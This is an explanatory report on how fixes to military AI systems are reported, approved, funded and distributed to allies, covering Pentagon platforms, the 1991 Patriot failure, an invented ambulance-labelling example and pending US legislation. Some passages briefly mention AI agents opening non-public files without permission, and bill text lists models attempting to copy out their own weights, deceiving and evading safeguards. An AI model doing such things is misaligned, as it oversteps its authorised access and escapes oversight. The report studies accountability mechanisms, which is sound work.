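# How safety fixes are approved, funded and shared with allies in military AI systems

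## What counts as a safety fix in a military AI system, and what steps does it pass through?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search intelligence reports, pick out objects in drone video, plan operations and, in some weapons, find and track targets. Faults turn up in these systems after they enter service, and some of them can kill people. A safety fix is a change to an AI system, its safeguards or its permitted use, made to reduce the risk of harm. It may be a new version of the software or a one-page order that forbids a certain use. It can reduce the risk only once it reaches the people who operate the system, some of whom may serve in another country's forces.

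Most of the public documents on the subject are American. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, examines the United States, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. Goussac and Boulanin still found it difficult to establish how states build their commitments to responsible military AI into what they buy.

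### The AI systems the Pentagon runs now

The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025) has two AI platforms with very many users. One of them, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 and offers commercial chatbots for unclassified work. The chatbots run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). At the end of August, versions of ChatGPT and Grok joined Google's Gemini on the platform (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

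The Maven Smart System, which the government owns and Palantir developed, is closer to the fighting. It combines drone video, satellite images, maps and intelligence reports to speed up the choice of targets. Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, reported that the number of users had doubled between January and September 2026, to more than 100,000. The Pentagon's chief AI officer credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. At about 340 targets a day, people have little time to notice a wrong label before someone acts on it. In October the Marine Corps opened Maven to all its commands, including reserves, according to Terrill (2026), in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*.

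Frontier models also run on classified networks, which are government networks for secret information, separated from the public internet. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put the systems of seven companies on these networks. Noury (2026), in *Pentagon freezes out Anthropic as it signs deals with AI rivals*, lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services; OpIndia's *Pentagon signs deals with 8 major tech companies to deploy AI* adds Oracle. Anthropic, whose models the military already used, was not included after a dispute over limits on use. By September about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, an official told reporters, including Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. Vincent adds that suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ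 between workspaces. A fix to one copy of a model may therefore leave a copy on another network unchanged.

The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which supports Maven and GenAI.mil, changed its name to the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Its programmes continue, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that outside experts have urged the Pentagon to publish more about the office, as it did under the old name.

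### Five kinds of fix

Retraining is the deepest kind of fix. The developer trains the model further, usually on examples of the situation it handled badly, which changes its weights, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers cannot confine the change to the one fault, so they repeat earlier tests to see whether it broke something that worked, which is called regression testing. The most useful training data, such as video from real operations, is often secret. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary at the Pentagon, said at the conference Harper covered that the department cannot train a model on a classified data set with computing power from commercial data centres.

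A developer can instead keep the model's weights as they are and change what surrounds the model. The safety stack is the set of filters, classifiers and monitoring that a developer runs around a model. A classifier here is a smaller program that sorts requests or answers into acceptable and unacceptable. Chat models usually also have a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before each user's request. Developers can change the safety stack and the system prompt much faster than the model, but the fault remains in the model, and a filter catches only the cases its designers thought of.

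Narrowing a system's permitted use requires no software change. An official tells users to stop using the system for a certain task or in certain conditions, or to use it only with an extra check. The order works if users receive it, understand it and obey it. Contracts may leave the military a lot of freedom to decide how it uses a system. CNA's *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies* cites a press report that Google's agreement allows "any lawful government purpose". Under terms that broad, tighter limits on particular uses would have to come largely from the military's own orders.

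A rollback returns the system to an earlier version, which also brings back any faults that the newer version had fixed. It can be very quick if someone has kept the earlier version working and knows which version each unit has. Configuration control is the procedure that records which version is in use and who may change it.

Another fix is to switch the system off, which removes the hazard it creates but brings back whatever hazard it was there to prevent. People may die if an air-defence radar is switched off, whereas switching off an office chatbot may mean a few hours' lost work.

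The Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit gives its project teams guidance on much of this process. For systems already in service, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, part of the toolkit, tells teams to monitor continuously, retrain often enough, and have procedures ready for disengaging, deactivating or rolling back a system that behaves in unintended ways. It also tells them to ask whether an update will involve "risky system downtimes".

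### Models in a data centre and models in the field

How hard a fix is to deliver depends heavily on where the model runs. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes an arrangement in which the models run only in the cloud. The company says it runs the safety stack itself, can update the classifiers, and puts no models on "edge devices" (devices in the field, such as drones).

With a hosted model, an engineer replaces one or a few copies, and every user gets the new version at their next request. Updates take longer on a classified network because the company's staff need permission and access. In October 2026, the Pentagon ordered a study of how vendors get the authorisation, network access and accounts to build and sustain their services on these networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

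Each weapon or sensor carries its own copy of the model. Technicians have to install the new version on every device, over a secure link, at a depot or by hand, and the device is out of service while they do it. Some devices will be on operations or have no link. A small processor may not have room for a safety stack, and unless the device records what it does, the developer learns little about how the model behaves after delivery.

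According to Goussac and Boulanin, a single weapon system may contain several AI components, such as those for navigation, combining sensor data and recognising patterns. Armed forces may acquire AI as part of a new platform, as an upgrade to an old one, or as software for use across several systems. A fix to one component can then disrupt another made by a different company.

### Who handles a fix, and in what order

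The developer builds the model and is often the only party able to retrain it. A cloud host supplies the computers, and an integrator, such as Palantir for Maven, joins models to military data and software. On the military side, a programme office manages the system's contract, budget and versions. An authorising official grants or withdraws the authority to operate, the formal US decision that a system's security risk is acceptable and that it may run on a given network. Commanders use the system and can restrict or stop its use in their own units. If another state's forces have the same system, an allied authority, usually the defence ministry or a service headquarters, has to adopt the fix too.

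From the fault to the cure, a fix passes through these steps:

1. Detect: a user, a tester or a monitoring program picks up the wrong behaviour.
2. Report: the news reaches somebody with the power to act on it, who may work for another organisation or another government.
3. Decide: an official chooses a kind of fix, or chooses to carry on without one. Carrying on may call for a risk acceptance, which is a written decision by an official of set rank to use a system despite a known hazard.
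4. Build: engineers retrain the model or rewrite the filter, or staff officers draft the order.
5. Test: testers check that the fix cures the fault, and run the regression tests.
6. Approve: the authorising official considers the security of the changed system. A change to a weapon may also need a weapons review, a state's legal check that its forces can lawfully use a new or modified weapon. Sometimes an official grants a waiver, which is permission to skip a required review or rule.
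7. Distribute: the new version or the order goes out. Allies may have to wait for foreign disclosure, the decision to release controlled military information to another government.
8. Install: units load the software or put the order into effect. In a coalition the result may differ from one contingent to the next because of a national caveat, a limit that one state places on the use of its forces or systems.
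9. Confirm: somebody checks that every copy has changed and that the fault has gone.

Fixes do not always follow this order. A ban on use leaves almost nothing to build, and a commander may switch a system off first and report afterwards. Goussac and Boulanin similarly observe that the phases of procurement as a whole often overlap and repeat when the purchase is software or AI.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, 1991

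One well-documented case includes nearly all of these steps, although it did not involve AI. The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks incoming aircraft and missiles by radar and uses a computer to direct interceptor missiles at them. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the Patriot battery protecting the air base at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not engage an incoming Iraqi Scud missile, which hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The fullest account is *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), report IMTEC-92-26 by the US General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates government programmes for Congress.

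The fault lay in how the computer handled time. Once the radar has detected a missile, the computer predicts where the missile will be next and processes only the radar returns from that area, called the range gate. The Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, and the computer multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, the digits of 0.1 repeat forever, and the Patriot's 24-bit registers cut them short. *Two disasters caused by computer arithmetic errors*, a University of Toronto computing page, gives the resulting error as about 0.000000095 seconds for each tenth of a second. Over 100 hours, or 3,600,000 tenths of a second, the error adds up to about 0.34 seconds. A Scud flying at about 1,676 metres per second covers more than half a kilometre in that time.

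GAO tabulated how the error grew with running time:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The distances in the table imply a faster missile, at about 2,000 metres per second. Project officials told GAO that a Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 per cent, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

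The Patriot's slightly slow clock should not have mattered by itself. Tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if both times carry nearly the same error, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of it. *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a July 1992 article by Skeel, traces the problem to an earlier software change. To cope with fast ballistic missiles, programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the clock time, but they did not insert it in all of the roughly half a dozen places that needed it. The computer was then subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so the whole accumulated error stayed in the result. Regression testing is meant to find cases like this, where an incomplete improvement makes a harmless error dangerous, but only a very long test run would have revealed this one. The Army ran such a test after the war.

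An ally detected the fault. US commanders had decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and their data reached the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, on 11 February. It showed a 20 per cent shift in the range gate after 8 hours. A simple calculation gives a 50 per cent shift after 20 hours, but GAO found that Army officials did not use the data to work out when the system would fail. They assumed that nobody ran a Patriot for 8 hours or more at a stretch. The Patriot was originally designed as a mobile system that would operate for only a few hours in one place. The officials did write a correction, which they released on 16 February, five days after the data arrived.

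On 21 February the project office sent a message warning users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and telling them a software change was coming. The office did not say how long "very long" was. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so an order to restart every few hours would have kept the error small without new software. The Army could have sent that order as soon as it had analysed the Israeli data.

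The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. Analysing the problem, then building and releasing the fix, had taken five days. Delivery took another ten, which officials blamed on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime. Each battery also had to shut down for at least one to two hours to install a new version, and the Army modified the software six times during the conflict.

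Internal Army documents obtained by the Associated Press differ from this account in places. *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (The Seattle Times, 1991) reports that the tape with the new software arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but was not installed at the battery until after the attack. Both dates can be right if the tape took two days to get from its point of arrival to Dhahran. The article also reports that operators received no alert bulletins. This is harder to reconcile with the message of 21 February, unless the message never reached the crews or the Army did not count it as an alert.

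It is also uncertain whether a prompt fix would have saved the barracks. Army investigators called the software error the most likely explanation but said nobody would ever know the exact reason for sure. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all. But the delays are well established, and most of them had little to do with programming.

### An invented example: ambulances in snow

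Suppose that an army flies drones with software that labels the vehicles in their video as cars, buses, ambulances or military trucks. This setting is realistic, as The Vanguard USA's *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons*, which relays reporting by DefenseScoop, lists object detection in drone video among Maven's sources. Now suppose an invented fault: the software labels some ambulances as military trucks when there is snow on the ground. Perhaps the training images included few winter scenes, or snow covers the red cross on the roof. An analyst who trusts the label could put an ambulance on a list of targets, although the law of war protects it. One copy of the software runs on a classified network and processes the incoming video. Each drone carries another copy, and an allied air force flies the same drones.

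The army could narrow the permitted use by banning the labels in snow. The order could go out the same day, but the army would lose the labels for much of the winter. Whoever drafts the order also has to define snow. If the order doesn't specify whether a thin or patchy covering counts, it repeats the mistake of the "very long run times" message.

The software could stay in use if a second person, an operator, had to check the video and confirm the label "military truck" in snow before anyone acted on it. This also narrows the permitted use, and it requires trained people at all hours. They would see the same white roof that the software labeled, probably in a hurry and with the label already on the screen, so they may agree with it too often.

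Retraining addresses the fault itself. The developer needs correctly labelled winter images of ambulances and trucks, and some of the best may be secret. Testers then have to run the retrained model on many images, including summer ones, because nobody can check it by redoing the key calculations, as GAO could with the Patriot correction. They have to look for new errors in both directions, since a model that labels more vehicles as ambulances may also start to label real military trucks as ambulances. The new version then has to get onto the network and onto every drone, including the ally's.

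A rollback would help only if an earlier version did better in snow, and switching the software off would also remove the labels in good weather. The army might combine the fixes by banning the labels in snow immediately, replacing the ban with the second confirmation once it has the operators for it, and dropping the confirmation once all the drones have the retrained version.

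## How do the authorities learn that a fix is needed?

### Who can see a fault

Users are often the first to see a fault, because they work with the system every day. An analyst who sees an ambulance labelled "military truck" in snowy footage knows that label is wrong, but she can't tell whether the software makes the same mistake whenever it snows unless somebody collects reports from other units. Users also miss some faults altogether. If a chatbot summarises fifty intelligence reports and leaves out the one that mattered, the summary looks fine to anyone who hasn't read all fifty.

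Test staff know the right answers in advance, so they can measure how often a system is wrong. But they test only some systems, and sometimes they test them late. In the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, Congress told the Pentagon to develop a standard method for assessing its AI models. The method is due in June 2027 and the assessments of major systems by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it each year, and systems still purely in research or testing don't count. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems, in very consequential uses, may have only a few users.

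The developer understands the model best but may see almost nothing of what it does on a classified network. With a commercial chatbot, its engineers can search conversation records for signs of trouble. On a classified network those records are secret, and the developer sees only what the military shows to company staff with security clearances. OpenAI runs its own safety stack for the Pentagon, which should let it see what its classifiers stop, but it would learn much less about wrong answers they weren't designed to catch. A developer whose model runs on drones also depends on the military to share the drones' recordings.

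Outside evaluators, such as university groups and government testing institutes, mostly work with the publicly sold version of a model. They can find faults that the military copy shares, but are unlikely to find those that come from the military's own data, its system prompts or the other software it has connected to the model. Their findings also have to reach a programme office that knows which of its systems contain the model.

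Allied forces use the same equipment in different places and in different ways, so they run into different faults. In 1991, for example, the US Army learned of the Patriot's clock error from Israeli data.

### The rules in force

No federal programme in the United States comprehensively monitors AI incidents or vulnerabilities, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. Rules do exist for related problems. A long-standing clause in Pentagon contracts gives companies 72 hours to report a cyber attack on networks that hold defence information. The fiscal 2026 act also orders the Pentagon to write security standards for AI systems and apply them to contractors. The standards must cover insider threats, tampering and data poisoning, which means corrupting the data that a model learns from.

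All of this is mainly about attackers, but the software that mislabels ambulances does so because it was trained on a poor set of images. If the mistake killed someone, the military would normally investigate as it does after other accidents, whatever the cause. If a contractor notices the fault before anyone has died, whether it has to report the fault depends on its contract, and most of these contracts are not public.

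For allies in the European Union, the AI Act includes a duty to report serious incidents with high-risk systems, but it exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Senator Gillibrand's bill

US Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) on 2 June 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Armed Services. The bill, which is not yet law, would require the Pentagon to put a reporting clause in its contracts with companies that supply frontier models. New contracts would need the clause from 30 days after the bill became law, and the Pentagon would have 90 days to add it to existing ones. A company would have to report incidents with any AI model it develops, hosts or provides, which on a plain reading includes models that the military does not use.

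The bill lists seven kinds of "covered incident":

| Covered incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Theft of model weights or unauthorised access to them, including credible evidence of an attempt, and attempts by a model to copy out its own weights | 72 hours |
| Attempts by a foreign adversary to get at sensitive information, systems or intellectual property | 72 hours |
| A compromise of the software, hardware, cloud or data supply chain | 72 hours |
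| Poisoning or unauthorised alteration of training data, system prompts, safety filters or update mechanisms | 72 hours |
| Discovery of a material vulnerability, backdoor or failure of access controls | 7 days |
| Materially concerning model behaviour that the company has not already disclosed to the Pentagon | 7 days |
| Anything else for which the Secretary of Defense considers timely notice necessary | None stated |

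Most of the list concerns security. Safety fixes would depend mainly on the entry for model behaviour, whose examples include deception, evasion of safeguards, unauthorised autonomous action and greater skill at cyber attacks. The entry also covers other behaviour that poses a significant risk to national security or to the Pentagon's operations, personnel or systems. The list does not mention harm to civilians, so a company's lawyers would have to decide for themselves whether a strike on an ambulance, for example, counts as a risk to operations.

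The ambulance software would probably fall outside the bill in any case, because the duty to report applies only to suppliers of frontier models. The definition appears to let the Secretary designate which models qualify, and a small vision model on a drone is unlikely to be one of them.

The 72-hour reporting period for an incident starts when it is discovered. The seven-day period for a vulnerability or a concerning behaviour starts when the company discovers something that the Pentagon's guidance specifies, or that a reasonable person would think likely to be material. The Pentagon would have 90 days to write this guidance, with examples. The first report can be incomplete. The company states what it knows about the incident, the models affected, the possible effect on military missions and the steps it has taken, and sends updates as it learns more.

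The company sends its report to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The Secretary then has to pass it to:

- the contracting officer
- the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (now the Super Intelligence Office)
- the Chief Information Officer
- the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment
- the National Security Agency's AI security centre
- the commander of US Cyber Command

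The bill sets no deadline for passing the report on. The list omits the units that use the model, authorising officials and allied governments. The Secretary may add other parts of the Pentagon and other federal agencies to it.

The Secretary has to notify the House and Senate armed services committees within seven days of receiving a company's first report. If everyone met the deadlines, the committees would learn of stolen weights within ten days of their discovery and of dangerous behaviour within fourteen. The seven-day limit also applies when the Pentagon discovers an incident itself.

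But the reporting clauses do not require the Pentagon to tell the developer anything. If soldiers found a dangerous fault in a chatbot on a classified network, the Secretary would have to inform Congress, but the engineers who could retrain the model might hear nothing. This is a serious omission because the developer often cannot see such faults itself, and a deadline for the developer would not fix that. Another part of the bill would help more with detection by requiring the Pentagon to have logging and continuous monitoring in place before it deployed AI for its riskiest uses, including support for lethal targeting.

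### Section 1501 of the House defence bill

The House draft of the next defence policy act has a much wider scope. In the version a subcommittee published in May 2026, Section 1501 of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* would create one programme to collect and act on reports of AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. It does not distinguish between frontier models and other AI, and it includes faults that appear in development and testing.

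Section 1501 defines an incident as an event in which an AI system causes unintended harm, operates outside its approved safety, legal or mission guardrails, or materially degrades performance in realistic conditions. Near misses count too if they could foreseeably have led to significant harm, so the ambulance label could be reportable even if the analyst corrected it before anyone acted on it. A vulnerability is an exploitable weakness or "systemic issue" that could, among other things, materially affect mission performance or create a safety risk.

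The draft requires "prompt" reporting but gives no number of days. Wiley Rein's lawyers also found it unclear who would have to report. An official designated by the Secretary would receive the reports and sort them by whether they need a response across the whole department, within one programme or only locally.

The strictest rule applies to faults in the department-wide category. The Pentagon would have to write a corrective action plan and confirm that its measures were in place before continuing to use the system. This comes close to an order to stop using the system until the fix is installed, but the draft adds "if any" after "mitigation measures", so a plan might contain none. The rule also gives officials a reason to put a fault in a lower category if they want to keep the system running. For faults that need a response from one programme, the official would coordinate whatever response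 seemed appropriate, such as retesting or limits on use.

Soldiers, civilian employees, contractors and subcontractors who report in good faith could use a protected channel, and the Pentagon could not punish them "on the basis of that report alone". *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* warns contractors that this protection may be narrower than they hope. If a company's report revealed that it had skipped a required test, for example, the Pentagon could presumably still penalise it for that.

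Section 1501 might also give developers more information about faults. The programme would have to include a way to share logs, system data and model information quickly when they are needed to analyse a fault. The draft does not specify who gets access, so developers would benefit only if the Pentagon includes them. Each year from 2027 to 2031, the Secretary would also have to give Congress an unclassified report on the number of incidents and vulnerabilities, figures that nobody can currently look up.

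None of this was law by mid-November 2026. The House committee approved its bill, which included the reporting programme, by 44 votes to 12 on 4 June (MeriTalk, *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*). The full House amended the bill and passed it by 216 to 212 on 22 July (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*). The Senate committee sent its own version to the floor in June, but Democrats blocked it on 14 July over the war with Iran (CBS News, *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*, 2026).

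Committee staff began to reconcile the two bills in September. On 17 November there was still no compromise text, and the law firm Holland & Knight expected no floor vote before December, in Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The size of the defence budget was the hardest issue. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle the policy bill and the spending bill at the same time, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*. Negotiators can still rewrite or drop section 1501, but its prospects seem reasonable because Basumallik and colleagues report that the House and Senate drafts include provisions on AI incident and vulnerability reporting.

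### The Medicare portal

A civilian case shows how slowly such news can reach another country. On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

The company took 44 to 74 of those days to notice, depending on when in August it found out, and another 10 to 40 to tell Canberra. A seven-day reporting deadline, had Australia been able to enforce one, would have saved 3 to 33 days. It would not have shortened the six weeks or more before the company noticed, so better monitoring would probably have saved more time than a stricter deadline.

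The case also shows a gap in the American proposals. OpenAI supplies the Pentagon, and an agent opening files without permission looks like "unauthorized autonomous action" in the sense of S. 4656. If the bill had been law and the Secretary had designated OpenAI's models, the company would probably have had to tell the Pentagon within a week of finding out. The bill would not have required anyone to tell Australia, a close US ally whose files the agent had opened. The same would be true of a fault in a targeting system that both countries used.

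### Should fast reporting be compulsory?

The main argument for a legal duty to report faults is scale. Many units use copies of the same model, so a fault that one unit finds is probably in the other copies too. If a labelling fault went unreported for a week, US forces would strike more than 2,000 targets in that time at the pace of the Iran campaign. Companies also have reasons not to report faults, since they may lose a contract or be embarrassed in front of a competitor. A legal duty at least means that honest companies are not the only ones taking those risks.

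Secrecy makes it harder to report faults, but less so than one might expect. S. 4656 does not require disclosures that conflict with the protection of classified material, and both proposals order the Pentagon to protect what people report. Engineers seldom need to know where a drone was flying or whom it was watching. A report that the software mistakes ambulances for trucks in snow may be enough for them to start work. However, someone with clearance has to write that report and may leave out a detail that turns out to matter, such as the camera angle.

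Lawyers at Wiley Rein worry about over-reporting and call the House definitions "incredibly broad". They have a point, because nearly every chatbot sometimes invents facts, and this could count as a systemic issue that affects mission performance. If only one in a thousand GenAI.mil users reported a fault each month, the designated official would have about 1,700 reports to sort, most of them probably trivial. S. 4656 has the same weakness because it sets no threshold of seriousness for attempts by foreign hackers. Large AI companies presumably face such attempts all the time, and each one could require a report within 72 hours and a notice to Congress a week later. The guidance would have to set a sensible threshold to keep important reports from getting lost.

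The alert also suggests that contractors may hesitate to show the government unfinished models if every vulnerability in them becomes reportable. That would be a bad outcome, because faults are cheapest to fix before anyone depends on the model. There is no evidence yet on how companies would react. A lighter reporting duty for models still in development might avoid the problem.

A report can also help an enemy if it leaks before the fix is in place. Under S. 4656, at least seven Pentagon offices and two congressional committees would learn of each incident, and each extra reader adds some risk. But users who are not warned will keep trusting a faulty system, and the enemy may already have found the weakness. The Pentagon could limit the technical details to a few people and immediately send users a short order telling them, for example, not to use the vehicle labels in snow. Anyone who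 intercepted the order would still learn something about the weakness. Section 1501 would let the designated official send such alerts, but the reporting clauses of S. 4656 do not provide for warning users.

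## Who must approve a fix before it is installed?

Once a programme office knows about a fault, several American officials may have to agree before anyone installs a fix. The programme manager decides whether a new version may replace the old one. An authorising official judges whether it is secure enough for the network, and an acquisition official formally accepts the remaining risk. Military lawyers may have to check a change to a weapon. If the weapon chooses its own targets, three of the most senior people in the Pentagon may also have to review it. Allied forces that use the same system have their own approval procedures.

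### The new version and the network

A fix must first pass configuration control. A programme keeps an approved description of its system, called the baseline, which includes the version of every piece of software. Anyone who wants to change the baseline proposes the change in writing, giving the reason, the parts affected and the tests needed. A board, usually chaired by the programme manager, then accepts or refuses it. The Pentagon's handbook on the subject, MIL-HDBK-61, gives emergency priority to changes that correct a condition that could kill or seriously injure people, so this step already has a faster route for safety fixes.

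AI gives the board more to track. A new system prompt can make a chatbot behave quite differently even though the model's version number stays the same, so the baseline has to include the prompt and filters as well as the weights. A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September 2026 covers the related problem of programmers using AI to write code. They must record the models, versions and significant datasets they used, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These rules would apply if engineers had a chatbot rewrite part of the ambulance software, but following them would not show which version of the software each drone carries.

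The authority to operate comes next. Under the Risk Management Framework, the Pentagon's long-standing procedure, a team sets out the security measures a system needs, an assessor checks them, and the authorising official decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The approval typically lasts up to three years. If the system changes, security staff assess the effect, and a significant change can go back to the authorising official. Whether a new set of weights counts as significant is largely a matter of judgement, because it may run on the same servers with the same access as the old set and yet respond differently to an attacker's prompts.

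A continuous authorisation, which the Pentagon set out in a 2022 memorandum, is better suited to quick fixes. The authorising official approves how a team builds, tests and monitors software, and the team can then release updates without seeking approval for each one. But the team must qualify in advance, so this doesn't help a programme that hasn't qualified by the time a fault is found. In September 2025 the Pentagon announced a successor to the framework, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which relies more on automation and constant monitoring and less on checklists. If it works as planned, more teams should be able to release fixes under a standing approval.

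All of this concerns security. The authorising official checks whether an intruder could get in through the software or whether it could leak secrets, but may not consider whether it can tell an ambulance from a truck. A model could therefore mislabel every ambulance and keep its authority to operate.

### Who may accept a known hazard

Until a fix arrives, someone has to decide whether units may go on using the system. The Pentagon's safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, bases that decision on how bad an accident would be and how likely it is. Any accident that could kill someone falls into the worst of four classes of severity. The likelihood then determines the level of risk, and the Pentagon's acquisition rules determine who may accept it:

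| Likelihood of a fatal accident | Level of risk | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent, probable or occasional | High | The acquisition executive of the armed service |
| Remote | Serious | The programme executive officer, who oversees a group of programmes |
| Improbable | Medium | The programme manager |

Since November 2025 the Pentagon has been replacing programme executive officers with "portfolio acquisition executives", so the title in the second row is changing. A user representative must also agree before anyone accepts a high or serious risk.

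Suppose analysts use the faulty labels through a snowy month in which the force strikes hundreds of targets a day. A strike on an ambulance would be at least an occasional event, and the risk would be high. If a ban on the labels in snow made such a strike remote, a less senior official could accept the remaining risk. That is sensible, but it gives a programme's staff a reason to estimate likelihoods optimistically, because a slightly lower estimate can move the decision much closer to their own office. Likelihoods are particularly hard to estimate for software, so the standard also rates software by how much control it has over dangerous functions, and uses that rating to set how thoroughly the programme must examine it.

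The standard also ranks fixes by preference. Removing the hazard by design comes first, and procedures and staff training come last because people forget them or get them wrong. By that ranking, retraining the ambulance software is the best fix and a ban is among the weakest, although it is far quicker.

The standard may not govern the ambulance fault. It deals with mishaps, meaning unintended death, injury or damage. A programme might argue that a strike ordered by an officer because of a wrong label is a targeting error and someone else's responsibility.

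### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sets stricter rules for autonomous weapon systems, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

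Many weapons are exempt from senior review. These include semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Certain weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles under an operator's supervision are also exempt, provided they fire only at equipment, such as incoming missiles. The directive does not cover unarmed drones.

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if a modified version differs substantially from the approved one in any of these respects:

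- the system's algorithms
- its missions
- the environments it is intended to operate in
- its targets
- the countermeasures that the enemy is likely to use

The difference must be large enough to take the weapon "outside the scope of what was previously approved". The directive sets no numerical threshold. If the armed services ask, a working group from the offices concerned advises them on whether a weapon needs a review. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, described the 2023 text as its first major update.

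Only some safety fixes require a weapon to be reviewed again. An order not to use an autonomous weapon in snow keeps it within the scope of its approval. Retraining the weapon on more winter images probably does too, if it was already approved for winter use and its targets stay the same. But if the reviewers had approved it only for deserts, a version that could cope with snow would need both reviews again because it would be for a new environment. Replacing the recognition software with a different kind of algorithm might also require both reviews, even if everybody agreed that the new one was safer.

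The directive also requires programmes to prepare for fixes. Before a weapon is fielded, the senior officials must verify that tests have shown engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. After initial operational testing, any further change must be tested to confirm that critical safety features still work. The amount of testing depends on the change. A revised operating state, such as a new search mode, gets its own additional tests, while a change in how the weapon moves from one state to another may require repeating the operational tests on the whole system.

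The vice chairman or any of the three under secretaries can ask the Deputy Secretary of Defense to waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver provision covers only the senior review and its conditions. The rules on testing changes and legal review are in other parts of the directive, so on a plain reading they still apply. The directive sets no time limit for a waiver.

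It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used either the review or the waiver. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet required the review. Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or those that did had received waivers. Asked again at a briefing in January 2023, an official would not comment on individual weapons, according to Human Rights Watch (2023).

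The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to carry out a review every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the update was due in early September. On 24 July, while the update was still pending, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should contain. By late November, nearly three months after the deadline, no revised text was publicly known. The Pentagon may have finished one without publishing it, but the fiscal 2024 defence act would still require a briefing to Congress within 30 days of the change.

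NSPM-11 also affects fixes from the developer. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it requires contracts to prevent vendors from disabling or degrading mission-critical systems without federal approval.

### When a modified weapon needs a new legal review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the law of war, applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". The state must determine whether international law would prohibit using the weapon or method in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention modifications, but in its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advises states to review a weapon again if they modify it in a way that alters its function.

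Most NATO members have joined the protocol. The United States has not, but it reviews its weapons as a matter of national policy. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, with no exception for small modifications. Presumably a lawyer can review a trivial modification in a short note.

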